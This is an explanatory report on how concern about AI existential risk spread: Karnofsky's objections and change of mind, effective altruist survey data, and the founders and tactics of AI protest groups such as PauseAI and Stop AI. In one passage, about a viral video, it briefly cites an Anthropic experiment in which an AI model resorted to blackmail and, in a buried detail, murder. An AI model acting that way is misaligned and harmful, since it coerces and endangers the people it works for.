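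Bostrom replied to the point about existing people that some of them might live long enough to benefit from settling space, if technology halted ageing. They would then lose an enormous amount through extinction, but also through a long delay, so they would have to trade safety against speed. This restores some of the case for hurrying that his main argument had removed.

Critics most often complain that the argument lets a tiny probability outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky's circle called this mistake Pascal's Mugging. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an immense number of people if you refuse. However unlikely you think this is, he can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, though philosophers disagree about what.

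The usual reply is that the probability of disaster isn't tiny. At 10–20%, existential risk looks like an ordinary danger that any sensible government would act on. But a donor also needs to know the probability that the donation will prevent the disaster, which can be minute even when the danger is large. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for humanity as a whole to act than for one person to donate $1,000.

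If the danger is large and people can reduce it, the case for doing so doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would have saved, on average, 60 million of the people alive in 2003. A commenter on the 2024 survey of effective altruists argued that most people in the movement who worry about AI expect trouble soon enough that saving people already alive is sufficient reason to act.

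Concern for the distant future still seems to matter to many of them. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found that people who thought the very long-term future was the most important consideration in doing good also tended to give AI a higher priority. Respondents who rated AI highly also wanted to give nearly twice as much to "longtermist" causes. This is weaker evidence, because the survey put all global catastrophic risks in that category, so someone who feared dying in an AI disaster in ten years would have chosen it too.

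### Holden Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky worked at a hedge fund before he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007. GiveWell looked for charities with good evidence that their programmes worked at a reasonable cost. That year he also began to meet supporters of the Singularity Institute, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. He found them interesting but did not think he should change his priorities.

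In June 2010 he wrote on the organisation's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion (GiveWell, 2010). But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate, and donors kept asking him why. In 2012 he answered them at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which made three main objections.

His first objection was that a superintelligence built to be friendly would still be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a proof that its machine was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched the machine on. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that codes are secure, and they still discover that a proof was wrong or proved the wrong thing. Nobody would have had decades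 of practice with superintelligence, or a chance to test the theory first.

Yudkowsky thought that a careful group might succeed. Karnofsky's objection was more pessimistic, because he thought that even the best group would probably fail. Karnofsky and the institute already agreed that a powerful machine acting on its own could destroy humanity, but they disagreed about the remedy.

In his second objection, Karnofsky proposed a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can take it or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could build a very capable tool and use it to study how to make agents safe. He thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming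 that powerful AI had to be an agent.

Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, so the sensible response was to stop people from launching such machines. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, thought the first objection depended on the second, because an imperfect theory of safe agents may still be better than none if nobody can make tools work or nobody is content with them. He and Yudkowsky also argued that tools had their own safety problems.

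His third objection was that the institute's theory would matter only in one very specific future, where a generally intelligent machine arrived in a sudden jump. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that the theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would end up looking irrelevant or meaningless.

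Karnofsky also doubted the institute itself. Its staff seemed to believe they reasoned better than other people, but had few achievements to support this. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky had found no clear statements of support from respected experts. People had told him that Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil were impressive supporters, but after hearing them speak, he suspected that both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation was good in general.

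Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. This helps explain why the institute and the influential charity evaluator kept talking after the evaluator's public attack.

### Why he changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had reversed several of his views. He explained the changes in full in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Open Philanthropy grew out of a GiveWell project to look for less conventional ways of doing good, and its decisions depended heavily on his judgement.

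His largest change of mind was about why the people who seemed qualified to judge the institute's arguments did not support them. In 2012 he assumed that every important topic has a community of qualified people, and he supposed that these experts knew of strong counterarguments but hadn't bothered to write them down. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason to dismiss it.

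Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its publication and found it a clearer statement of what the institute had been saying for years without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. The January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico removed most of his remaining doubt, though he thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of the book.

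He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of the institute he had criticised.

He also became less confident about tools, though he still thought they might work. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, which may make an agent easier to build than a tool. His proposed tool was supposed to show its reasoning, but deep learning produces systems whose reasoning is very hard to inspect. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 and thought them unlikely. He also noticed that no AI researcher was using his distinction between tools and agents to criticise Bostrom's book, so it could not be the unspoken counterargument he had imagined.

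In his 2016 account, he did not withdraw the first objection, and did not need to, because it supports the view that AI is dangerous. He did not directly answer the third either, but he mentioned that in 2015 he had significantly changed his estimate of when very powerful AI would arrive. An early arrival would weaken the third objection by leaving less time for lesser programs to transform the world first.

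Most of this removed reasons for dismissing the danger. If experts haven't studied a question, their silence isn't evidence either way. The points about deep learning, reinforcement learning and timing concerned the technology itself, but in his account they mattered less than the discovery that the experts had no better answers.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced one another. He gave effective altruists credit for spotting AI risk early, which made him trust their judgement more. He then counted that greater trust as one reason to take their arguments about AI seriously. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can't count spotting the risk among the movement's successes, and so has less reason to trust its arguments about AI.

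### Working without feedback

Karnofsky's 2012 objections were based on a general belief that individual reasoning is very unreliable, and that people succeed mainly by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. A business that sells a bad product finds out when it loses money, but a group that works on preventing extinction from AI may never find out whether it helped.

The problem remains. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe it as a special difficulty for donors in this area, because some of the dangers may appear only in the future and nobody can study them yet.

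Karnofsky softened his view after reading history. He and his colleagues went through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many came close to what the donor had planned. Research laboratories such as Bell Labs had done valuable work with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had reasoned from simple principles to conclusions that most of his contemporaries found repugnant. Many of those conclusions, including legal equality for women and an end to the punishment of homosexuality, now look right.

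These examples show that someone can be right without much feedback. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because historians pay more attention to Bentham than to people whose equally simple reasoning led to nonsense. Karnofsky thought this was only part of the explanation, since a few foundations had produced many successes and some scientists had been right about several unrelated subjects. Even so, engineers at Bell Labs got feedback, because they could test whether a transistor worked. Karnofsky still thought that most effective altruists took the lack of feedback too lightly.

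### What carried over from the first cause

The habit these campaigners most clearly brought with them was ranking causes. Open Philanthropy asked how important each cause was, how much attention it already received and how far money could help. AI risk did well on the second question because hardly anyone was working on it, so Karnofsky worried in 2015 that Elon Musk's gift and the success of *Superintelligence* had made it less attractive. A campaigner who had chosen AI out of fear would have welcomed the added attention, so his worry suggests that he was comparing causes.

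The same method led Open Philanthropy to both farm animals and AI. Neither animals nor people not yet born can vote, complain or pay for help, so their problems are easy to neglect, and this attracts people who look for neglected problems. People who already accept that a chicken's suffering counts have also had practice in following an argument that most people find odd.

Friendships also had an effect, though its size is hard to judge. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a former member of Bostrom's institute, and encountered other people's ideas through him, but he called his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. In 2009 Grace lived with people who worried about AI and was still unconvinced after months of argument, so company alone was not enough to persuade her. Still, friendships gave both of them years of conversation with believers, which people seldom seek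 out about an idea they have already dismissed.

Karnofsky enjoyed the community's explicit reasoning and lack of politeness, and suspected that this made him overrate its arguments. He tried to become more like people with conventional achievements. After spending time with both groups, he decided that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about such questions, and he gave up. He may have been right, but if his earlier suspicion was correct, he would also have been likely to side with the community.

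Others came to AI after a break with religion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that many early rationalists learned core lessons from arguing with believers, often their own parents. Yudkowsky's lesson was that no higher power will prevent a disaster and that parents, teachers and institutions may fail too. Carlsmith sympathises, but adds that constant vigilance has drawbacks, so people have to ask how likely a danger is and not just whether it is possible.

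All of these people were also willing to change their careers. Grace chose a doctorate to suit a job she hoped to get, and Karnofsky moved from evaluating charities to making grants for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says he left in April 2024.

### How many people switched

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked effective altruists whether they had changed causes. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined the movement. Of the 784 who named their earlier cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change.

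They moved to a wider range of causes than the stories of Ord and Grace might suggest. When respondents to the survey had to choose one broad area, a little over half of those who had switched picked the long-term future, which includes AI along with pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophic risks. Among people who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, more had switched to AI than to any other single cause, but they were well under half of the group.

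More committed members of the effective altruism movement were more likely to have switched to AI risk. They may have heard more arguments for focusing on it, or people who already found those arguments appealing may have become more involved. Surveys that question a new sample each time can't separate these explanations. They also miss people who left the movement, perhaps because they disliked its turn towards AI. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers a later wave, reported that 31.5% of respondents thought they would probably not have joined if the movement had supported different causes.

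In the latest results, from 2024, about 1,850 people rated the causes. AI risk was a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. Poverty had been clearly ahead in 2015. The 2024 results do not show how many people changed their minds rather than arriving with different views.

In the 2019 survey, the odds of giving animal welfare a higher rating were about seven times as high for vegetarians and vegans as for other respondents, after the researchers allowed for other differences. They found no comparably strong connection between diet and concern about AI, so the movement's many animal advocates did not simply switch their concern from animals to future people.

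### People who stayed

Most respondents in 2019 had never changed cause. Of those who chose global poverty when they could pick only one area, 84% had never switched, so few had moved to poverty from another cause. The 84% doesn't measure how many people who began with poverty stayed with it, because it excludes those who left.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work on poverty and animals inspired much of effective altruism, stayed with those causes even though he knew the case for reducing existential risk well. He warned against making existential risk the movement's public face because he thought that would threaten its broad appeal. He could object to this strategy without thinking that the danger was imaginary.

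The movement as a whole remains divided. In 2024 the average survey respondent wanted about 37% of its resources to go to people alive now or in the near future, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Respondents who considered themselves highly engaged would give 39% to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged.

Karnofsky did not think everyone should follow him. In 2016 he still recommended GiveWell's charities to people with little time to investigate, and he rejected the claim that a rational person who cares about future generations cannot give to those charities. He wrote that readers who kept his old views after hearing his reasons were not necessarily unreasonable.

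## What did the founders of AI protest groups bring from earlier campaigns?

The effective altruists who took up AI risk mostly went into research and grant-making, and for years hardly anyone protested in the street. On 23 May 2023, seven people gathered outside a Microsoft building in Brussels and called on governments to pause AI development. Several campaign groups have formed since. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, Holly Elmore founded a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, and Guido Reichstadter co-founded Stop AI. Andrea Miotti's ControlAI works mostly through lawmakers and online video.

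In 1994 the sociologists David Meyer and Nancy Whittier described "social movement spillover", in which one movement passes people, tactics, organisational habits and frames (ways of presenting an issue) on to another. Reichstadter fits this theory well because he had already campaigned on climate change and abortion rights. The other three have no known record of street protest before they took up AI.

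### Why protest began in 2023

According to Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, advocates had long deliberately excluded the public. They believed a few very able people with enough money and access to officials could solve the problem. They also feared that publicity would start a race to build the machines they were warning about. This fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

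The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities and think tanks, and in the American government. People who had friends at DeepMind and grants to advise officials had little reason to join public protests.

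OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training the largest AI systems for six months. The letter gave protesters a simple demand. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it also inspired PauseAI's name, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI goes further than the letter, asking for a pause that lasts until developers can prove that their systems are safe.

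Three of the founders say the new chatbots made the danger feel real. Elmore told PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* that she had known for many years that AI might cause problems in her lifetime, but felt it very strongly once a computer could talk to her naturally. Reichstadter first worried about powerful AI in college, and ChatGPT made his fears more concrete. Meindertsma had found AI risk an interesting abstraction for about seven years. He told Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024) that around the launch of GPT-4 he accepted that the danger could come soon, and cried every few days for about two months. He compared this to grieving after the diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

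These accounts explain the timing better than spillover from earlier campaigns does. But millions of people tried ChatGPT without organising a protest, so the founders' backgrounds may still help explain why they organised one.

### Joep Meindertsma, Holly Elmore and Andrea Miotti

Meindertsma is a Dutch database engineer who ran a software company. The nearest thing to activism in his published biography is Argu, an online platform he co-founded to involve people in public decisions. In 2023 he put his job on hold to start PauseAI in Utrecht. "We were not professional protesters," he said of the group in Brussels. Many who joined later protests were software or AI engineers, and he was trying to recruit more widely.

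Meindertsma planned for protests to attract journalists, whose stories would get people talking. This worked at first, when a journalist spent half an hour with the seven protesters in Brussels and wrote about them for Politico. Later protests got almost no coverage. Meindertsma thought this was because the story was no longer new, so PauseAI put more of its effort into recruitment.

Argu may also have influenced the group's message. Meindertsma objects that a few people in AI companies are deciding the fate of humanity without giving anyone else a say, and PauseAI's *About Us* calls for "democratic control" of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). But this is a common complaint about powerful companies, and he could have arrived at it without building the platform.

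Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she organised effective altruists from 2014 to 2020. She then researched wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. *AMA*, a fundraising appeal for PauseAI US, presents this history as her experience for the job. She had experience recruiting people to a cause, but her published biographies mention no street protest before 2023. That year she organised protests against Meta's public release of its language models and ahead of the British government's AI summit, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.

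Holly Elmore seems to have brought a moral frame from her work on animals. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she describes existential safety as "every person and every animal's safety" and says she feels a duty to protect sentient creatures. Her reason for choosing protest sounds more like effective altruism, since after the pause letter she saw something she could do that nobody was trying. Some campaigning experience came from her organising director, Felix De Simone, who had run climate canvassing campaigns.

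Miotti's background is in policy. His profile in the career directory The Org, *Andrea Miotti*, which is not his own account, lists work as an economics and Asia editor and as a technology-policy consultant in Brussels. In June 2022 he became head of strategy and governance at Conjecture, an AI company. Neither this profile nor the one at ControlAI includes any earlier activism.

Miotti's methods suit that career. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti discussed comparisons with tobacco regulation. A campaigner can borrow such a comparison from public health without having belonged to an earlier movement.

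### Guido Reichstadter's earlier protests

Reichstadter studied mathematics and physics and worked as a jeweller in Florida. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) recounts that in April 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's offices to draw attention to climate change. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion two months later, he climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington, which closed it to traffic, and stayed there for 28 hours.

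In live video from the top of the bridge, he said protesters needed to bring the government and the economy to a halt peacefully, because disruption would give them a bargaining position. He thought holding a sign for a couple of hours and going home was not enough (DCist 2022). He promised to form an organisation for "nonviolent, illegal, civil disobedience" on abortion rights. In 2024 he and Sam Kirchner, whom he had met through PauseAI, founded a group that used these methods against AI companies.

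| What he brought | Earlier use | Use against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike | Two weeks over climate change, 2022 | 30 days outside Anthropic, 2025 |
| Blockade | A Washington bridge, over abortion rights, 2022 | The doors of OpenAI's offices |
| Appeal as a parent | On the bridge "for my daughter" | To ensure "there's a world for my children" |

Sources differ on when he moved to San Francisco. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, gives 2022, while Morgan says he first came in 2024. The later date fits better with his campaigning in Washington in mid-2022 and the founding of Stop AI in 2024.

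During the 2025 hunger strike, he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing such systems or explain to him in person why Amodei had the right to endanger people. Several news outlets covered the strike, but Anthropic did not respond publicly.

Reichstadter's model was the American civil rights movement. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, he said that the arrest of 5,000 schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, changed public opinion and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. A weakness of the comparison is that the children were already suffering under segregation every day, and their arrests made that injustice visible to the whole country. Extinction by AI has not happened, so the arrest of a man at OpenAI's door shows how strongly he believes in the danger but not that it exists.

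He still campaigns for other causes. In May 2026 he spent five days on the same Washington bridge, protesting against both AI and the war in Iran. He told Washingtonian (*DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!*, 2026) that the climb was an unplanned, emotional reaction to an event about AI held by Senator Bernie Sanders.

### What spread to other people

Reichstadter had already used the hunger strike to protest over climate change, and within days of starting one over AI in 2025, two men with backgrounds in AI began their own outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that they had not coordinated beforehand. But one of the men, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, said he was there in support of Reichstadter. The other, Sheremet, had dropped out of a master's degree in AI. He told Dazed he had realised that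 the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, rather than a technical one.

Activists also came to AI protest from other movements. Wynd Kaufmyn met Reichstadter and Kirchner at a protest in support of Palestine and later joined Stop AI's leadership. She told Morgan that the AI problem exists because corporations run the world and don't care what happens to people. Stop AI first warned about extinction, but after members elected Matthew Hall as leader in autumn 2025, it also began to talk more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Activists from other causes could join without first accepting a theory about superintelligence.

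Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion now mentor Stop AI. They try to build healthy relationships through mutual care, which they call "regenerative culture". Stop AI adopted this practice after a crisis in the group, so its founders did not bring it from earlier campaigns.

In early 2026, PauseAI organised a march in London with a new group called Pull the Plug. Roger Hallam, the founder of Extinction Rebellion, had announced the new group's launch. About 300 people attended the march at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. That is small for a London march, but PauseAI's largest protest as of 2024 had drawn perhaps 20 people, by Meindertsma's account.

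Some campaigners learned from another movement by studying it. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws lessons from the protests against genetically modified crops. Small protests won a lot of coverage then too, and sudden events turned European opinion towards regulation. The essay argues that direct pressure is less likely to work on AI companies, because they respond less to short-term profit than biotechnology companies did. A group with no experienced protesters could use this advice, so similar tactics alone don't prove that people from one movement brought them to another.

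### Non-violence and breaking the law

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but PauseAI's code of conduct requires members to obey the law, while Stop AI has blocked entrances and chained doors shut. Elmore told Goldman that she kicked Reichstadter and Kirchner out of PauseAI over this difference.

Stop AI's willingness to break the law closely matches the plan Reichstadter announced from the bridge in 2022. PauseAI's caution more likely comes from a wish to look respectable than from protest experience. PauseAI's (2023) announcement of its first protest already referred to a code of conduct for protesters, although Meindertsma had never been involved in protest. Elmore says PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its message closely so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

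Stop AI has had trouble holding its founders to its principles. Reichstadter left in August 2025 after internal disputes, though the group says it removed him. In November it expelled Kirchner after he allegedly hit Hall in a dispute over access to the group's money. Hall said Kirchner had told him he was finished with non-violence. A member warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to AI workers, and OpenAI locked down its offices, although Stop AI members said they knew of no specific threat.

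On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, and said he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI also condemned the attack. The suspect had once asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

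Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment.

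Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change did not lead to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate campaigners say that everyone may die within a few years. One attack is too little evidence to show whether warnings about AI radicalise people, but it does show that a group cannot enforce its code of conduct on everyone who reads its posts, only on its members.

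### The dispute over public campaigns

The commentator Anton Leicht argues against building a popular movement. He thinks AI safety has two main political assets, respected experts and a public that vaguely favours regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. To attract enough supporters, campaigners would have to take up data centres, child safety and other grievances. Politicians could then pass laws on those subjects without addressing the risk of extinction.

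Violent language can damage a campaign's credibility. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its work with the public. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

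Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, makes the strongest case for taking the issue to the public. He expects Congress to pass laws on AI whatever the safety advocates do, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape them. Experts alone cannot match the industry's money. One political fund backed by AI executives and investors has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy wants advocates to form alliances with workers, parents and voters because these groups have power of their own.

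The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found in a poll that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Leicht can use this finding to argue that a mass movement will campaign about something else, while McCoy can use it to argue that a cause with so little support needs allies.

The older fear, that publicity would start a race, is much less convincing now because companies are already racing and their executives have heard the arguments about superintelligence. Leicht's worry is better supported, since Stop AI did broaden its message when it tried to recruit more people. But a narrow message isn't much use if nobody with power acts on it, and years of private persuasion did not stop the race.

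Some of the most committed insiders have turned to public campaigning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published a book for general readers in 2025, met Sanders in February 2026. The next month, Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest that Trazzi organised.

### The turn to online video

By spring 2026 several groups were paying for online video as well as organising protests. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with an established creator had 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make videos and other material about AI safety. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley trained creators, including former climate activists, to cover the subject.

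Campaigners who use video again have to decide what to emphasise. An online critic accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and "strategic conflation" over existential risk. Miotti replied that they had talked about the risk consistently for years, and that he had argued in TIME in 2023 for international coordination to prevent it. He also said they were among the first to push others in AI safety to speak up.

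Creators also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said that a video of his about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The research paper did mention murder, but as a detail he had found buried in it.

View counts do not measure how many people changed their minds. Hank Green, the presenter whose programme ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he took the warnings seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

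## How do people come to adopt the view?

In 2009 Katja Grace knew of about 20 people near San Francisco who worried that AI might end humanity. By 2023 students were discussing the danger in clubs on about 20 university campuses. A group can come to share an unusual belief through selection, where people already inclined towards it find one another, or through persuasion, where people change their minds after meeting someone who holds it. Often both happen, because someone curious about an idea is more likely to seek out the people who later convince them.

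Life stories are a poor guide to whether the arguments or people's openness to them mattered more, because people remember the argument that convinced them better than what made them willing to listen to it.

### Conversion and friendship

The sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) proposed an influential model of how people adopt a belief that most of society rejects in *Becoming a World-Saver*. They studied a small religious group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, identify its members as early followers of the Unification Church. At least one of the two sociologists observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, and they interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown an interest without joining. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts,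 and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15.

They concluded that a person joins only if seven conditions hold:

1. The person feels a strong and lasting tension between life as it is and life as it should be.
2. They understand their problems in religious terms, and not in psychiatric or political ones.
3. They find established churches inadequate and think of themselves as seekers.
4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as leaving college, moving to a new town or losing a job.
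5. They form a close bond with a member, or already have one.
6. They have few close ties to outsiders, or those ties no longer hold them back.
7. They spend a great deal of time with members. Without this, they may profess the belief but will not work for it.

Friendship was a major reason people converted in this account. The first American converts included three housewives who were neighbours, the husband of one of them, and his workmate. Several people grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine hard to accept. Lofland and Stark wrote that conversion in the end meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

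One weakness of the model is that Lofland and Stark drew its conditions from the same 15 people whose conversions it was supposed to explain. They also admitted that many people live with worse tensions than the converts did, and that most people probably have some frustrated ambition. Almost anyone looking back on their life could find a tension and a turning point in it. According to Breschel, Lofland later said he had never meant the model for wider use, only as an example of how to build one for a particular movement.

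The model is still useful for studying the early advocates of concern about AI, because its claim about friendship is specific enough to test. If the model applies to them, they should have formed bonds with people who held the view before adopting it themselves.

### David Krueger's afternoon

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says he was, as far as he knows, the second person to go into AI largely because he worried about human extinction. In late 2012 he was giving up on a career as a musician and considering graduate study in anything from physics to sociology. He had signed up for some online courses and happened to settle on Geoffrey Hinton's lectures about neural networks. Hinton's team had just won the most competitive contest in image recognition by an unprecedented margin.

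Krueger had assumed that AI with human-like abilities was at least a century away, but it now seemed more like a couple of decades. He recalls deciding in a single afternoon that he had to join a research group working on deep learning, the method Hinton taught.

He was already prepared to find this alarming. In 2007, when he started at Reed College in Oregon, a fellow student who admired Ray Kurzweil convinced him that AI would be the most important event in human history. As an undergraduate he became more cynical about technology. Economists had once predicted a 15-hour working week, but people still worked long hours, and some still starved although there was enough for everyone. He thought competition could drive people to replace themselves with machines bit by bit, even though nobody wanted that.

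Krueger's worry therefore differed from Nick Bostrom's story of a machine with a badly chosen goal. He knew that some people on the internet were making arguments like Bostrom's and thought the arguments were pretty good, but he was never quite convinced that a superintelligence would necessarily want to take over. He thought people might build one that would because they were reckless or negligent.

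The turning point in Lofland and Stark's model fits Krueger well, and his disappointment with society could count as the tension they describe, but their claim about friendship doesn't fit him well. When he began his master's degree in Montreal in 2013, he expected that AI researchers either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing humanity, or had never thought about the risk. Most had never thought about it. Over drinks one evening, he told his labmates that a superhuman AI would probably consume the Earth, and they looked at him as though he were crazy.

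In early 2015 Krueger argued for taking the risk seriously on his research group's mailing list. He wrote 21 of the 66 replies, and Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, wrote 11. Bengio had played down the danger on the radio and thought people were worried because they had read too much science fiction. Krueger kept his view for years among colleagues who mostly rejected it. Lofland and Stark's model predicts that they would have talked him out of it.

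Bengio later changed his mind and became a prominent advocate. By then, Krueger and others had spent years arguing with AI researchers, but AI had also improved enormously in those years. Bengio may have changed his mind because of the arguments, the improvements in AI, or both.

Other early cases fit the model just as poorly. Jaan Tallinn read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays for most of a year before contacting him, so Tallinn's belief came before their friendship. Grace spent months among people who held the view without sharing it. Holden Karnofsky fits better because he came round to the view after years among effective altruists, though he thought friendship had been a fairly minor influence.

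One reason for the difference is probably that advocates of concern about AI published their written arguments online. Tallinn could read them alone on his phone, whereas a recruit to the 1960s religious group could hardly learn its doctrine without meeting a believer, because the group spread its message mainly in person. Friendship may still have determined who kept reading and who gave up their job.

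### Belief and action

Many people accept an argument and do nothing about it. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam published a study of this gap in the American civil rights movement. He used applications to Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign in Mississippi that was dangerous for volunteers, to compare 720 people who went with 241 who withdrew.

Everyone in the comparison had sympathised with the cause enough to apply, so sympathy alone could not explain who went. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. McAdam argued that strong belief makes a person inclined to take part, and that experience and friends in the movement draw them into doing so.

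This is better evidence than Lofland and Stark's, because McAdam could compare the participants with similar people who stayed at home. But his applicants had already decided that segregation was wrong, and his comparison does not explain how they came to think so.

His findings fit some recruits to AI protest well, such as Wynd Kaufmyn, who met the founders of Stop AI at a protest for another cause. They fit the founders of the protest groups less well, because only Guido Reichstadter is known to have protested before. Ties to participants also can't explain how anyone founds a group that has no participants yet.

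For years, Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, would have counted among those who did not take part. There must have been many others like him, but nobody has a list of them, whereas McAdam could find his 241 because they had filled in a form.

### How a community keeps a belief going

By the early 2020s, a newcomer could find much more than a few friends and some essays. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Shazeda Ahmed worked, she and her colleagues contend in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". An epistemic community is a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

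The researchers asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices had built this community and kept it going. They mapped the community and analysed four kinds of activity in detail: online forums together with career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. Their paper begins with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety research on the forums. She eventually realises that the community that shaped her main decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

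Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped design a class on human extinction, noticed that the community's forums work like peer review, with writers revising their posts in response to comments. Students also post career advice there, so a newcomer can learn, find readers and get a job through the same people.

Forecasters in the community estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. Students learn to do the same and adjust their own "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability of such a disaster. These numbers make it easier to see where two people disagree. But newcomers with no basis for an estimate tend to start from other people's, which can draw them towards the group's usual answer.

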